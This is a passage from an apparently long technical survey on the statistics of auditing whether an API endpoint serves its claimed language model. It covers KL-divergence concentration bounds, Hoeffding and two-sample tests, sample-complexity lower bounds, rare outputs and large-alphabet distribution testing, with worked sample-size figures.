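The proof uses the moment generating function of nD(P̂||P), which is the average of exp(λnD(P̂||P)) over all samples, with λ between 0 and 1. If this average is small, large divergences must be rare.

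With two outcomes, exp(nD(P̂||P)) is the probability of the observed count i under the sample's own rate i/n, divided by its probability under the true rate p. The expected λ-th power of this ratio is a sum over i, where each term is a weighted geometric mean of the two probabilities, with weight λ on the first. Because the logarithm of a binomial probability is concave in the rate, each term is at most the probability of i under the rate (1 − λ)p + λi/n.

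Agrawal then shows that the sum of these new terms does not depend on p at all. This is surprising, since p appears in every term, but the derivative with respect to p turns out to be zero. Setting p to zero leaves a polynomial in λ whose coefficients are all at most 1, so the sum is at most 1 + λ + λ² + …, or 1/(1 − λ). The chain rule extends this to k outcomes, with one factor for each of the k − 1 comparisons:

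E[ exp(λnD(P̂||P)) ] ≤ (1 − λ)^(−(k−1)).

Markov's inequality then bounds the probability of a divergence of at least ε by e^(−λnε)(1 − λ)^(−(k−1)). The bound is smallest at λ = 1 − (k − 1)/(nε), and substituting this value gives Agrawal's formula. This λ is positive only when ε exceeds (k − 1)/n, which is why the formula requires that condition.

With k = 5, ε = 0.05 and 270 draws, nε is 13.5 and the best λ is 0.704, which gives a bound of 0.0097. With 269 draws, the bound is just over 1%.

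Agrawal's prefactor grows with the radius ε, so the method of types gives a smaller bound at very large radii. For five outcomes and 270 draws, Agrawal's bound is smaller at every radius between 0.015 and 0.67 nats, which covers most differences an auditor would be unsure about.

Guo and Richardson (2021), in *Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy*, keep the exact polynomial instead of replacing it with its limit for large n. Their bound is always tighter than Agrawal's, but an auditor has to find the best λ numerically. In the running case, it reduces the number of draws only from 270 to 264.

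Mardia and colleagues conjecture that the prefactor can be reduced further, to 2(1 + (k − 1)/n)^n, which stays below 2e^(k−1) for every n. If the conjecture is true, 186 draws are enough in the same case.

### Wilks' chi-square approximation

Statisticians usually rely instead on a theorem that Samuel Wilks published in 1938. If the draws come from P and k is fixed, the distribution of 2nD(P̂||P) approaches a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom as n grows. The auditor looks up the value that a variable with this chi-square distribution exceeds with probability α, then divides it by 2ε to get the number of draws. For five outcomes and α = 1%, the value is 13.28, which gives 133 draws.

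With five outcomes the approximation is (1 + nε)e^(−nε). It has the same exponent as the bounds, but its prefactor is only 7.65 at 133 draws, compared with about 7,100 for Agrawal's at 270 draws.

Wilks' theorem describes a limit, however, and gives no guarantee at any particular n. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin all land the same way with probability 0.00195, but the chi-square approximation gives 0.0002, about a tenth of that. An auditor who relied on the approximation to set a very low false-alarm rate could be wrong by a factor of ten. Guo and Richardson plot the chi-square curve next to their bounds for reference only, and warn that it "might not be a valid bound".

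The error is usually modest for less extreme thresholds. Balsubramani computed exact probabilities for several small alphabets. With ten draws and four or five equally likely outcomes, a chi-square radius meant to contain 95% of samples contained 92%. By 80 draws, the coverage was within one percent of the exact figure in every case examined. The radius from the method of types, computed with the looser count (n + 1)^k, was 2.5 to 5.5 times the exact radius and contained at least 99.99% of samples.

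Most of those references had equally likely outcomes, and in the most uneven one, the rarest outcome had a probability of 10%. Audits often involve rarer outcomes. In the five-category example, 133 draws from the reference contain fewer than three full compliances on average, and the approximation tends to be less reliable when expected counts are that low.

### How the bounds compare

A bound on a probability is useful only when it is below 1. Each method's bound falls below 1 only when the radius is large enough, and this minimum radius shrinks as n grows. The table gives the minimum radius for five outcomes at two sample sizes, followed by the number of draws needed for a radius of 0.05 nats and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

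| Method | Smallest useful radius, 200 draws | Smallest useful radius, 2,000 draws | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of types | 0.090 | 0.0136 | 531 |
| Equal split into k − 1 parts (Mardia and colleagues) | 0.042 | 0.0042 | 535 |
| Recursion (Mardia and colleagues) | 0.046 | 0.0063 | 286 |
| Agrawal | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 270 |
| Guo and Richardson | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 264 |
| Chi-square approximation (no guarantee) | any | any | 133 |

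Agrawal's radius is (k − 1)/n. The radius for the method of types is larger by a factor of at least ln(1 + n/(k − 1)), which grows with the number of draws. No valid bound can have a radius much smaller than Agrawal's, because D(P̂||P) averages about (k − 1)/(2n) in large samples from the reference (0.010 at 200 draws), and samples about that far from P are not improbable. Bhatt and Pensia (2021), in *Sharp Concentration Inequalities for the Centered Relative Entropy*, bound the deviation from that average instead, which mainly helps when k is very large.

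A small useful radius does not guarantee a small sample. The bound for the equal split drops below 1 early, but then falls so slowly that this split needs the most draws.

Guaranteeing the false-alarm rate raises the number of draws from 133 to 270. If the chi-square formula is roughly right at 270 draws, the test's false-alarm rate is about one in 50,000, while the auditor asked for one in 100. At 531 draws, the same formula gives about one in 12 billion.

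When an auditor knows P, exact calculation or simulation is a better choice than the bounds. The exact probability of each type class is easy to compute, and 133 draws in five categories give about 14 million types, few enough for a computer to add up their probabilities. Simulating samples from the reference is even easier, and Wu and colleagues already do this to reach their verdicts. The bounds are more useful when an auditor must commit to a number of draws before learning the reference probabilities, or wants one number that is valid for many references. A second party can also check the bounds with a pocket calculator.

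### What the bounds assume

All the bounds in the table rest on the same five premises:

1. The alphabet is finite, and the auditor fixes it before reading the replies. The number k enters every prefactor.
2. The draws are identically distributed.
3. The draws are independent.
4. The auditor fixes n in advance. Each bound limits the chance of landing outside the ball at one chosen sample size only.
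5. There is one reference distribution, and the auditor knows it. The test measures divergence from P itself, so an estimate of P brings in a sampling error that the bounds leave out, and a provider with several honest configurations has no single P to put at the centre of the ball.

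## From false alarms to telling two distributions apart

The ball bounds limit how often an honest endpoint's sample falls outside the KL ball, but not how often a changed endpoint's sample falls inside it. In the two-outcome example, an auditor who makes 283 draws and flags the endpoint at 15 or more compliant replies keeps false alarms below 1%. But if the model's true compliance rate is 5%, about 55% of such samples contain fewer than 15 compliant replies, and the auditor misses the change. To keep misses rare as well, the auditor has to put the threshold between the two distributions and make more draws.

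From here on, P0 stands for the reference and P1 for the served model, which leaves Q free for the distributions in between.

### Hoeffding's test

The rule "flag the endpoint when D(P̂||P0) is at least r" usually goes by the name of Hoeffding's test, after his 1965 paper. A miss happens when draws from P1 produce a type inside the ball. Each such type Q has probability at most exp(−nD(Q||P1)), so the types nearest to P1 dominate, and the miss exponent is

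e(r) = min D(Q||P1) over all Q with D(Q||P0) ≤ r.

KL divergence is convex in its first argument, so the inside of the ball is convex, although the outside is not. Csiszár's bound for convex sets therefore applies, and the miss rate is at most exp(−n e(r)) for every n and any number of outcomes, without the prefactor that the false-alarm bound needs.

A larger radius makes false alarms rarer and misses more common. The table shows this for an auditor who looks only for a rise from 2% towards 5%. Both error regions are then intervals, so neither error bound needs a prefactor, and the last column is ln 100 divided by the smaller exponent.

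| Flag at or above | False-alarm exponent | Miss exponent | Draws for 1% on both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.00059 | 0.00800 | 7,788 |
| 3% | 0.00222 | 0.00488 | 2,079 |
| 3.28% | 0.00352 | 0.00352 | 1,309 |
| 4% | 0.00793 | 0.00113 | 4,088 |
| 5% | 0.01628 | 0 | no number suffices |

The best threshold for equal error rates is the point where the two exponents meet. With two outcomes it solves q ln(0.05/0.02) = (1 − q) ln(0.98/0.95), which gives q = 3.28%. In general, Cover and Thomas show, the meeting point is a distribution proportional to P0^λ P1^(1−λ) for some λ between 0 and 1. The exponent there is the Chernoff information,

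C(P0, P1) = −min_λ ln Σ_a P0(a)^λ P1(a)^(1−λ),

and no test can make both error rates shrink at a faster exponential rate than this.

The method of types adds a prefactor of n + 1, which raises the requirement from 1,309 draws to about 3,640. Even 1,309 is conservative, because at that size the auditor flags at 43 or more compliant replies, and the actual false-alarm and miss rates are both close to 0.1%, about a tenth of what the auditor asked for. An exact binomial calculation shows that 779 draws are enough if the auditor flags at 26 or more, and that no cut-off on the count works with a smaller sample.

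### One test for every alternative

Hoeffding's test does not require the auditor to know P1, yet its miss exponent is optimal. Csiszár proves this by looking at one type class at a time. Suppose a test rejects more than half of the sequences in the class of some type Q inside the ball. Sequences of one type are equally likely, so the test's false-alarm rate is at least half the probability of the class, and therefore at least exp(−nD(Q||P0))/(2N), where N is the number of types. Since D(Q||P0) is less than r and N grows only polynomially in n, this bound exceeds e^(−nr) once n is large. A test with false-alarm exponent r must therefore accept at least half of every class well inside the ball. When the draws come from P1, the accepted sequences in the class of Q have total probability at least exp(−nD(Q||P1))/(2N), and all of them are misses. Applying this bound to the Q nearest to P1 gives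 the exponent of Hoeffding's test.

Csiszár proves the theorem for a single reference and for a set of permitted references. The version for sets matters when an honest service has several configurations.

Most auditors ask only for a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1%, rather than one that shrinks exponentially. The radius can then shrink towards zero as n grows, and the miss exponent rises to D(P0||P1). By Stein's lemma, no test can exceed that exponent. For 2% against 5%, the exponent is 0.0121 nats per draw. If the auditor instead fixes the miss rate and drives down false alarms, the best false-alarm exponent is D(P1||P0), or 0.0163 nats per draw. In both cases, the first distribution in D is the one whose error rate stays fixed.

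Like Sanov's theorem, Stein's lemma describes a limit. Dividing ln 100 by 0.0121 suggests 380 draws for a 1% miss rate, less than half the true requirement of 779. Harsha, Ravi and Koch (2024), in *On the Second-Order Asymptotics of the Hoeffding Test and Other Divergence Tests*, give the next term in the expansion. For the best test of two known distributions,

−ln(miss rate) ≈ nD(P0||P1) − z√(nV),

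where V is the variance of the log-likelihood ratio under P0 and z is the normal quantile for the false-alarm rate, 2.33 at 1%. In the two-outcome example this gives 1,293 draws, which overshoots by about as much as the first estimate fell short. The expansion leaves out terms that grow like ln n, and these still matter at such sample sizes.

The second term is more useful for comparing tests. Harsha and colleagues show that for Hoeffding's test, the square root of a chi-square quantile with k − 1 degrees of freedom replaces z. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this square root is 2.58 for two outcomes, 3.64 for five and 6.02 for twenty. An auditor who doesn't know what change to expect therefore needs more draws, and the number of extra draws grows with the number of possible outcomes.

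In the five-category example, the Chernoff information is 0.0152 nats. A likelihood ratio test built for this particular served model keeps both errors below 1% with 303 draws. Hoeffding's test, with a radius near 0.024, needs about 550 if the auditor uses Agrawal's bound for false alarms and the convex bound for misses. Part of the gap comes from slack in Agrawal's bound, and part comes from testing for departures in every direction rather than only toward this served model.

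Harsha and colleagues also replace the KL divergence in Hoeffding's test with other measures of difference. At a fixed false-alarm rate, every smooth divergence they consider gives the same miss exponent. A large family that includes the chi-square and Rényi divergences also gives the same second term, so the choice among them makes little difference in large samples. Tests that use divergences outside this family can do better than Hoeffding's test against some alternatives and worse against others. An auditor who strongly suspects that certain outcomes have shifted could choose a divergence to suit, but the paper only suggests this and does not develop such a test.

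### A lower limit on the number of draws

The sample sizes given so far are sufficient, and a short argument gives a minimum that every test needs. Let kl(a, b) be the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions whose probabilities of "yes" are a and b. Suppose a test has both error rates at most δ, and let "yes" mean that the auditor reports no difference. The probability of "yes" is then at least 1 − δ under the reference and at most δ under the served model, so the divergence between the two verdict distributions is at least kl(1 − δ, δ).

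The verdict is a coding of the n draws into two outcomes, and coding cannot raise a KL divergence. Because the draws are i.i.d., the divergence between the two distributions of the whole sample is n times the divergence for one draw. Hence

n D(P0||P1) ≥ kl(1 − δ, δ).

For δ = 1%, the right-hand side is 0.98 ln 99, or 4.50 nats, and dividing by 0.01214 gives a lower bound of 371 draws. Exchanging P0 and P1 gives a valid but weaker bound of 277. The 371-draw bound holds however the auditor analyses the replies, so no other statistic can reduce the number further with the same grader.

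A different measure of overlap gives a higher lower bound on the number of draws. Let B be the sum of √(P0(a)P1(a)) over all outcomes, which is 0.9965 here. The total variation distance between the two distributions of a whole sample of n draws is at most √(1 − B^(2n)). A test with both error rates at 1% needs a distance of at least 0.98, and so at least 462 draws. The true minimum is 779 draws, which lies between this lower bound and the 1,309 draws that the convex bound guarantees are enough.

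In *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) look for formulas that are correct up to a constant factor at every sample size because, they argue, asymptotic exponents give no concrete guarantee for finite samples. When the two error rates are equal, the required number of draws is on the order of ln(1/δ)/(1 − B), which is about 1,318 in the example. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) gives explicit constants for the average of the two errors. If the two models are equally likely beforehand and the auditor wants an average error of 1%, its formula gives a requirement of between 280 and 1,118 draws. This fourfold range is wide for setting a budget, but it can rule out a plan with far too few draws.

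The quantity kl(1 − δ, δ) also appears in other kinds of audit. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) study audits that certify how a model's accuracy rises with the number of answers it samples per question, up to K, when it keeps the one that a verifier scores highest. They prove that every valid audit generates at least 7K kl(1 − δ, δ)/(32w) answers on average, where w is the permitted error in this accuracy curve. With K = 64, w = 1/32 and δ = 5%, the minimum is about 1,190 answers. Their own audit used 79,133 answers on a benchmark of 100 questions, mainly because of factors that the bound leaves out, such as noise in the answers to each question.

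### Two unknown distributions

To test for a change over time, the auditor compares n draws from last month, whose type is A, with n draws from today, whose type is B, and asks whether both samples come from one distribution P. If they do, both types will be close to P, but the auditor cannot measure their divergence from P because P is unknown.

The average of the two types, M = (A + B)/2, can stand in for it. For any P,

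D(A||P) + D(B||P) = D(A||M) + D(B||M) + 2D(M||P).

The last term is never negative, so the left-hand side is smallest when P = M. Harsha, Ravi and Koch (2026) find the same result by direct minimisation in *Second-Order Asymptotics of Two-Sample Tests*. The first two terms on the right add up to twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence of A and B, JS(A, B), which is symmetric and which the auditor can compute from the two samples alone.

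The false-alarm bound now takes three steps. If both samples come from P, the probability of a particular pair of types is at most exp(−n[D(A||P) + D(B||P)]), since the samples are independent. By the identity, this is at most exp(−2n JS(A, B)). Adding up over all pairs with 2JS(A, B) ≥ ε, of which there are at most N², gives

Pr( 2JS(A, B) ≥ ε ) ≤ C(n+k−1, k−1)² e^(−nε).

P has dropped out, so the bound holds whatever the common distribution is.

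Squaring the number of types makes the prefactor very large. For five outcomes, ε = 0.05 and a 1% false-alarm rate, the bound requires 1,084 draws from each endpoint, compared with 531 when the reference is known. Agrawal's argument reduces the 1,084 draws to 398. His bound on the moment generating function applies to nD(A||P) and nD(B||P) separately, and the two bounds multiply because the samples are independent. This gives his formula with 2(k − 1) in place of k − 1.

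The chi-square approximation gives 133 draws per endpoint, the same as for a known reference. In large samples from a common source, 4n JS(A, B) has a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, because fitting M to the data uses up the other k − 1. Both bounds drop the term 2D(M||P) but still allow for all 2(k − 1) degrees of freedom. Most of the extra draws they require to control false alarms therefore come from looseness in the bounds. An unknown reference does require more draws when the auditor also wants to limit misses.

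### Gutman's test and unequal samples

The samples need not have the same size. Suppose the auditor has a reference draws for each suspect draw. Gutman's test flags the endpoint when

a D(A||M_a) + D(B||M_a), with M_a = (aA + B)/(1 + a),

exceeds a threshold. With a = 1 this is the test on twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Gutman's original problem was classification, in which a new sample comes from one of two sources and there is a training sample from each. According to Zhou, Tan and Motani (2018), in *Second-Order Asymptotically Optimal Statistical Classification*, his rule compares the new sample with only one of the training samples and is still optimal in the following sense. Any rule whose false alarms decay as fast for every pair of sources has at least as high a miss rate for each pair.

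Zhou and colleagues also checked the theory by simulation, with two binary sources at 20% and 22.8%. At 5,000 draws, the logarithm of the simulated false-alarm rate fell by 0.00134 per draw, close to the predicted 0.00123. The simulated rate was below the theoretical curve, and they attributed the gap to the large polynomial factor in the method of types.

For misses, the auditor needs a version of Sanov's theorem for two samples from different sources. Zhu, Chen and Chen (2018), in *Exponentially Consistent Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, prove one in order to analyse kernel tests, which can compare texts without first sorting them into categories. Let the first sample have n draws from P0 and the second m draws from P1, and let c be the limit of n/(n + m). The probability that the pair of types falls in a set E of pairs then shrinks exponentially in n + m, at a rate equal to the smallest value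 in E of

c D(R||P0) + (1 − c) D(S||P1).

As with the original theorem, E must be regular enough for the types to approach its nearest member. On a finite alphabet, the proof multiplies the two type-class bounds and uses the fact that the number of pairs of types is still polynomial in the sample sizes.

A two-sample test misses a difference when the types R and S are close. With equal samples and a fixed false-alarm rate, the miss exponent is therefore the minimum of D(R||P0) + D(R||P1) over a single distribution R, and Zhu and colleagues show that no two-sample test can beat it. The minimizing R is proportional to √(P0 P1), and the exponent is −2 ln B, twice the Bhattacharyya distance. In the example, R has a compliance rate of 3.17%, so a miss is most likely to happen when the 2% model complies more often than expected and the 5% model less often, with both samples showing about 3.17%.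 An auditor who tolerates few false alarms has to accept such a pair as showing no change, since an unchanged service with a rate of 3.17% would routinely produce it.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound at finite sample sizes. A test with a false-alarm rate of at most δ for every common distribution must report no difference with probability at least 1 − δ when both samples come from R. By the same data-processing argument, n[D(R||P0) + D(R||P1)] must be at least kl(1 − δ, δ). For 2% against 5% and δ = 1%, the test needs at least 644 draws from each endpoint.

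Harsha and colleagues (2026) find that the choice of divergence matters no more with two samples than with one. Tests based on any smooth divergence between the two types have the same miss exponent, and those using KL, Jensen–Shannon or Rényi divergences also share the second-order term.

### The price of not knowing the reference

The table compares the best exponents per draw from the suspect endpoint for telling 2% from 5%. In the last column, each of those draws comes with one draw from the reference.

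| What the auditor wants | Known reference | Equal-sized reference sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed false-alarm rate, fewest misses | 0.0121 | 0.0070 |
| Fixed miss rate, fewest false alarms | 0.0163 | 0.0069 |
| Both error rates equal | 0.0035 | 0.00175 |

The exponent in the last row is half as large, so ignoring prefactors, the auditor needs about 2,630 draws from the suspect endpoint instead of 1,309, plus another 2,630 from the reference, or about four times as many requests in total.

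The sample size needed for a guarantee is larger. The bound on misses again needs no prefactor, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is convex in the pair of types. For false alarms, using the squared number of types as the prefactor gives roughly 6,800 draws from each endpoint, and the version of Agrawal's bound gives about 4,000. The usual normal approximation for comparing two proportions, which carries no guarantee, gives about 1,600 when the auditor looks only for a rise. That is also about twice the exact one-sample figure of 779, so the doubling does not depend on the method.

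An auditor who can easily collect more replies from a trusted copy can recover most of the loss in the exponents. Zhou and colleagues show that the exponents approach those of Stein's lemma as the reference sample grows relative to the suspect sample. Miao and colleagues, for example, have 20 reference replies for each suspect one. At that ratio, the exponent for false alarms in the two-outcome example is 0.0152, or 93% of its value for a known reference, and the exponent for misses is 0.0117 instead of 0.0121. An auditor checking whether a model has changed since last month can't do this if they saved too few replies then.

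### A rare outcome that makes the divergence misleading

KL divergence can suggest a sample size that is wrong by a large factor. Suppose the reference produces some harmful reply with probability 10^(−30), which for practical purposes is never, and the served model produces it once in a thousand replies. Then

D(P1||P0) = 0.001 ln(10^27) + 0.999 ln 0.999 ≈ 0.061 nats,

almost the same as the divergence in the five-category example. Dividing ln 100 by 0.061 suggests 75 draws.

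In 75 draws, the served model has only a 7% chance of producing the harmful reply at least once. The other 93% of 75-draw samples contain only replies that the reference also produces, so no analysis of them can reveal the difference. To see the harmful reply at least once with 99% probability, the auditor needs 0.999^n ≤ 0.01, which takes 4,603 draws.

The divergence is an average, and here one event dominates it. A single harmful reply adds 62 nats to the log-likelihood ratio, while every other reply subtracts 0.001. The average of 0.061 nats per draw is correct, but almost no actual sample of 75 has an average near it. The divergence is the exponent for false alarms at a fixed miss rate. It would matter to an auditor who wanted a false-alarm rate of 10^(−100), but for a target of 1%, one harmful reply is enough to flag the endpoint.

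Reversing the arguments gives D(P0||P1), which is about 0.0010 nats. The lower limit from data processing is then 4,501 draws, just below the true requirement. The Chernoff information is about 0.0009, which leads to roughly 5,000 draws. An auditor who plans for a fixed false-alarm rate should therefore use D(P0||P1) or the Chernoff information. The radius of a KL ball is a divergence with the reference as its second argument, so dividing ln(1/δ) by the served model's distance from the centre of the ball is the mistake that leads to 75 draws.

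The radius matters too. With 4,603 draws, one harmful reply puts the type 0.013 nats from the reference. With the radius of 0.05 nats from the five-category example, the test would flag the endpoint only after four harmful replies, and it would miss the served model about a third of the time. The two-outcome bound with prefactor 2 allows a radius of 0.0012 nats at this sample size for a 1% false-alarm rate, so one harmful reply is enough to flag the endpoint.

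Pensia and colleagues study the limiting case, in which the reference never produces the outcome and D(P1||P0) is infinite. They show that the right sample size can depend on the auditor's prior belief. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that the service has the fault and wants an overall error probability of 0.1%. The only possible error is to overlook the fault, so the condition is 0.01 × 0.999^n ≤ 0.001, and 2,302 draws are enough. If the auditor is instead 99% sure of the fault, clearing the service takes 6,895 draws. The asymptotic formula does not include the prior and gives about 6,900 in both cases.

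These figures assume that the grader gives the rare reply its own category. If the grader merges it with another kind of reply that both models produce 1% of the time, the auditor has to tell 1% from 1.1%. The lower limit for 1% errors then rises from 4,501 draws to about 95,000.

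## The number of possible outputs

The examples so far had two or five outcomes because a grader sorted each reply before the auditor counted the results. An auditor who counts tokens or texts directly still has a finite alphabet, so the bounds still hold. But k appears in every prefactor, so the bounds soon require more draws than anyone could make.

### From a few categories to a vocabulary

Suppose the auditor records only the first token of each reply. The Llama 3 models that Gao and colleagues audited have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The table shows how many draws the one-sample test needs for a radius of 0.05 nats and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

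| Outcomes | Method of types | Agrawal's bound | Chi-square approximation (no guarantee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 531 | 270 | 133 |
| 100 | 11,400 | 2,650 | 1,350 |
| 1,000 | 115,000 | 22,000 | 11,100 |
| 128,256 | 15 million | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |

For a large alphabet, Agrawal's bound requires slightly more than (k − 1)/ε draws, or about 20 for every token in the vocabulary. Tightening the false-alarm target from 1% to 0.1% adds only about 5,000 draws to the 2.6 million.

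A sharper proof could not reduce the required number of draws by much. Even if an endpoint matches a uniform reference over k possible outputs, a sample of n draws diverges from that reference by about (k − 1)/(2n) nats on average. For k of about 128,000 and 1.28 million draws, that average is 0.05 nats, so a test with a threshold of 0.05 nats would wrongly flag the endpoint about half the time.

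One remedy, which Bhatt and Pensia also use, is to measure how far the empirical divergence is from its own average. *Finite-sample concentration of the empirical relative entropy around its mean* (Agrawal, 2022) shows that these deviations are no more variable than those of a gamma distribution with shape 2k and rate n/2. For a deviation of 0.05 nats, about 62,000 draws, fewer than one for every two tokens, then keep the false-alarm rate below 1%.

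This controls false alarms but makes misses harder to bound. When a sample is drawn from Q, its average divergence from the reference P is D(Q||P) plus its average divergence from Q, and the second term is smaller when Q is more concentrated. If the reference is uniform, a sample of 62,000 draws from it diverges from it by about 1.04 nats on average. A served model that used only half the vocabulary would be 0.69 nats from the reference but would raise the average by only 0.25 nats.

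Real next-token distributions are far from uniform. A model asked to name a colour gives almost all its probability to a few dozen tokens. An auditor who knows those probabilities can simulate the test and get by with far fewer draws. The bounds in the table don't account for this concentration because they hold for every reference distribution.

### Whole replies are almost always new

With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the number of possible 50-token outputs is 128,256^50, or about 10^255. Agrawal's bound would require more than 10^256 draws, so it gives no usable guarantee at any feasible sample size.

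The test itself also breaks down. If all n replies in a sample differ, each has a frequency of 1/n, and the divergence of the type from the reference P becomes

D(P̂||P) = −(1/n) Σ_i ln P(y_i) − ln n,

where y_i is the i-th reply. For an honest endpoint, the first term is close to the entropy of P. If each token contributes 1 nat of entropy, a 50-token reply has 50 nats, and 1,000 honest replies diverge from the reference by about 43 nats. A test with a radius of 0.05 would always flag them. Repeats would not help until n was enormous. With e^50 equally likely replies, the first repeat would typically come after tens of billions of draws.

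In the formula, the statistic now depends on the replies only through their average log-probability under the reference. An auditor who recentred the statistic could detect a model whose text is more or less predictable than the reference's, but not one that writes different text with the same average log-probability. The likelihood ratio test was among the weakest one-sample tests that Gao and colleagues compared in this setting.

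The problem is worse with two samples and an unknown reference. If no reply appears twice, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two types is exactly ln 2 whether or not the model has changed, so it cannot be used to detect a change.

Any test that treats replies as unrelated labels has little power when replies rarely repeat. Gao and colleagues ran such a test on 50-token continuations of Wikipedia passages, using 25 prompts and ten replies per prompt from each source. It detected watermarked or compressed models in 4% to 5% of trials, no more often than its nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. On programming problems, where a model often writes the same solution twice, the same kind of test detected the most heavily compressed version 77% of the time.

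### Sorting replies into categories

The simplest way out is to merge replies into a few categories, as in the earlier examples. To see what this costs, write Q_c and P_c for the probabilities of category c, and Q(·|c) and P(·|c) for the distributions of replies within it. The chain rule then gives

D(Q||P) = Σ_c Q_c ln(Q_c/P_c) + Σ_c Q_c D( Q(·|c) || P(·|c) ).

The first sum is the divergence between the coded distributions, and the second is the divergence lost in coding. The second sum cannot be negative, which proves the data-processing inequality. In the five-category example, merging the four categories other than full compliance loses 0.0460 of the 0.0623 nats.

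Coding texts into categories preserves control of false alarms. If two endpoints have the same distribution over texts, they also have the same distribution over categories, and every earlier bound applies with k equal to the number of categories. The only risk of a coding that discards too much information is that the test will miss a real difference between the endpoints.

The choice of categories can matter more than their number. Suppose the auditor in the five-category example puts full compliance and refusals with reasons into one group and everything else into another. The reference's outputs fall into the first group 32% of the time and the served model's 47%. This split keeps 0.0486 of the full 0.0623 nats, three times as much as the split by compliance. With 0.0486 as the radius, the auditor needs 110 draws for a 1% false-alarm rate under the two-outcome bound. Under Agrawal's bound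 for all five categories, with 0.0623 as the radius, the auditor needs 216.

But the auditor would have to know in advance what had changed to choose that split, and redrawing the categories after reading the replies can create the appearance of a difference where none exists. In the extreme case, an auditor with 250 replies from each endpoint, all different, could define a category as "replies that appear in the suspect's log". It would contain all of the suspect's replies and none of the reference's, even if both endpoints served the same model. An auditor who wants to learn the categories from data can use some of the replies to choose them and run the test on the rest, in which case the bound applies only to the replies used in the test.

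Even a reasonable way of grouping outputs, such as by correctness, can hide large differences between models. Gao and colleagues tested several versions of Llama-3.1 8B on 20 programming problems. A version compressed to 4 bits per weight solved none, and Perplexity's endpoint solved 6%. These scores are similar, but the compressed version produced gibberish, while Perplexity's endpoint produced ordinary code with mistakes in it.

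### Counting coincidences

Distribution testing, a field of theoretical computer science, studies how few draws are needed to separate two distributions over k outcomes without merging any outcomes. Fewer than k draws are often enough, because two draws that give the same outcome are informative even when most outcomes never appear.

Suppose the reference is uniform over k outcomes, so two draws match with probability 1/k. If an endpoint's distribution is at total variation distance t from uniform, two of its draws match with probability at least (1 + 4t²)/k. A sample of n draws contains about n²/2 pairs. An unchanged endpoint produces about n²/(2k) matches, with a standard deviation of about n/√(2k), and the changed endpoint produces at least 2t²n²/k more. This minimum excess equals one standard deviation at n = √k/(2√2 t²). For the Llama vocabulary and t = 0.15, that is about 5,600 draws,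 and holding both error rates to 1% takes roughly 26,000. By Pinsker's inequality, a distance of 0.15 implies a divergence of at least 0.045 nats, so these figures are comparable with the 2.6 million draws that Agrawal's bound gives at a divergence of 0.05.

Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability*, give the exact rate for a known reference, up to a constant factor. To keep both error rates below δ, the auditor needs on the order of

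( √(k ln(1/δ)) + ln(1/δ) ) / t²

draws, and no test can do better for every reference. Counting coincidences does not achieve this rate when δ is very small, because a few outcomes that happen to recur many times can inflate the count. Their test for a uniform reference simply computes the total variation distance between the sample's type and the uniform distribution. Earlier researchers had assumed that this could not work with fewer draws than outcomes, since even an honest sample is then very far from uniform. It works because a sample from a changed endpoint is noticeably farther still.

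For two unknown distributions, the rate is higher. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, prove that it is on the order of

k^(2/3) ln^(1/3)(1/δ) / t^(4/3) + ( √(k ln(1/δ)) + ln(1/δ) ) / t².

With k = 128,256, t = 0.15 and δ = 1%, the formula for a known reference gives 34,000 and the formula for two unknown distributions gives 87,000. Neither result specifies its constant factor, so these figures can be used to compare the two problems but not as sample sizes.

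Their two-sample test splits the draws from each endpoint into two halves. Let X and X′ be the counts of an outcome in the two halves from one endpoint, and Y and Y′ the counts from the other. The statistic adds up

|X − Y| + |X′ − Y′| − |X − X′| − |Y − Y′|

over all outcomes. If both endpoints have the same distribution, the differences between endpoints are on average as large as those within them, so the expected total is zero. An outcome that appears only once among all the draws contributes exactly zero. A log in which every reply is new therefore gives a total of zero, and this test also fails on long texts.

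An auditor who can easily sample the reference can take more draws from it and fewer from the suspect endpoint. The 2020 paper shows that with about k extra reference draws, the number needed from the endpoint falls to the rate for a known reference distribution. For single tokens, an auditor with the weights can make 128,256 draws locally with little compute.

These rates describe the worst case. *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (2023), which extends the theory to draws from differing distributions, points out that the uniform reference is the hardest one to test against. For a particular reference P, according to *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016), the quantity that replaces √k is, up to logarithmic factors,

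( Σ_a P(a)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The number of draws needed to test whether outputs match a known reference distribution p grows with the 2/3-norm of p, (Σ pᵢ^(2/3))^(3/2). For a uniform distribution over k outputs, this norm is √k, or about 358 for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. If one token has a probability of 90% and a hundred others have 0.1% each, it is only 2.7, so a prompt with a predictable answer can need far fewer draws than the vocabulary size suggests. For 50-token replies, however, √k is about 5 × 10^127, and even a reference spread evenly over only e^50 texts would need tens of billions of draws.

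The number of draws needed also depends on the choice of distance. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) shows that no number of draws is enough to detect every gap above a given KL divergence for all references. As with the rare harmful reply in the previous section, one outcome can keep the divergence at 0.05 nats while the chance of seeing it shrinks towards zero. Total variation avoids this problem because a rare outcome can contribute only as much as its probability.

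Tolerating small differences takes many more draws. To accept any endpoint within a total variation distance of t/2 from the reference and reject any beyond t, an auditor needs on the order of k/ln k draws, even when the reference is known. For the Llama vocabulary, k/ln k is about 11,000, compared with 358 for √k. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) relates the number of draws needed for this tolerance to properties of the reference, including how hard it is to learn and how many outcomes carry most of its probability. Auditors of real services would often want such a tolerance, since small numerical differences between machines are common and usually harmless.

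### Comparing similar replies

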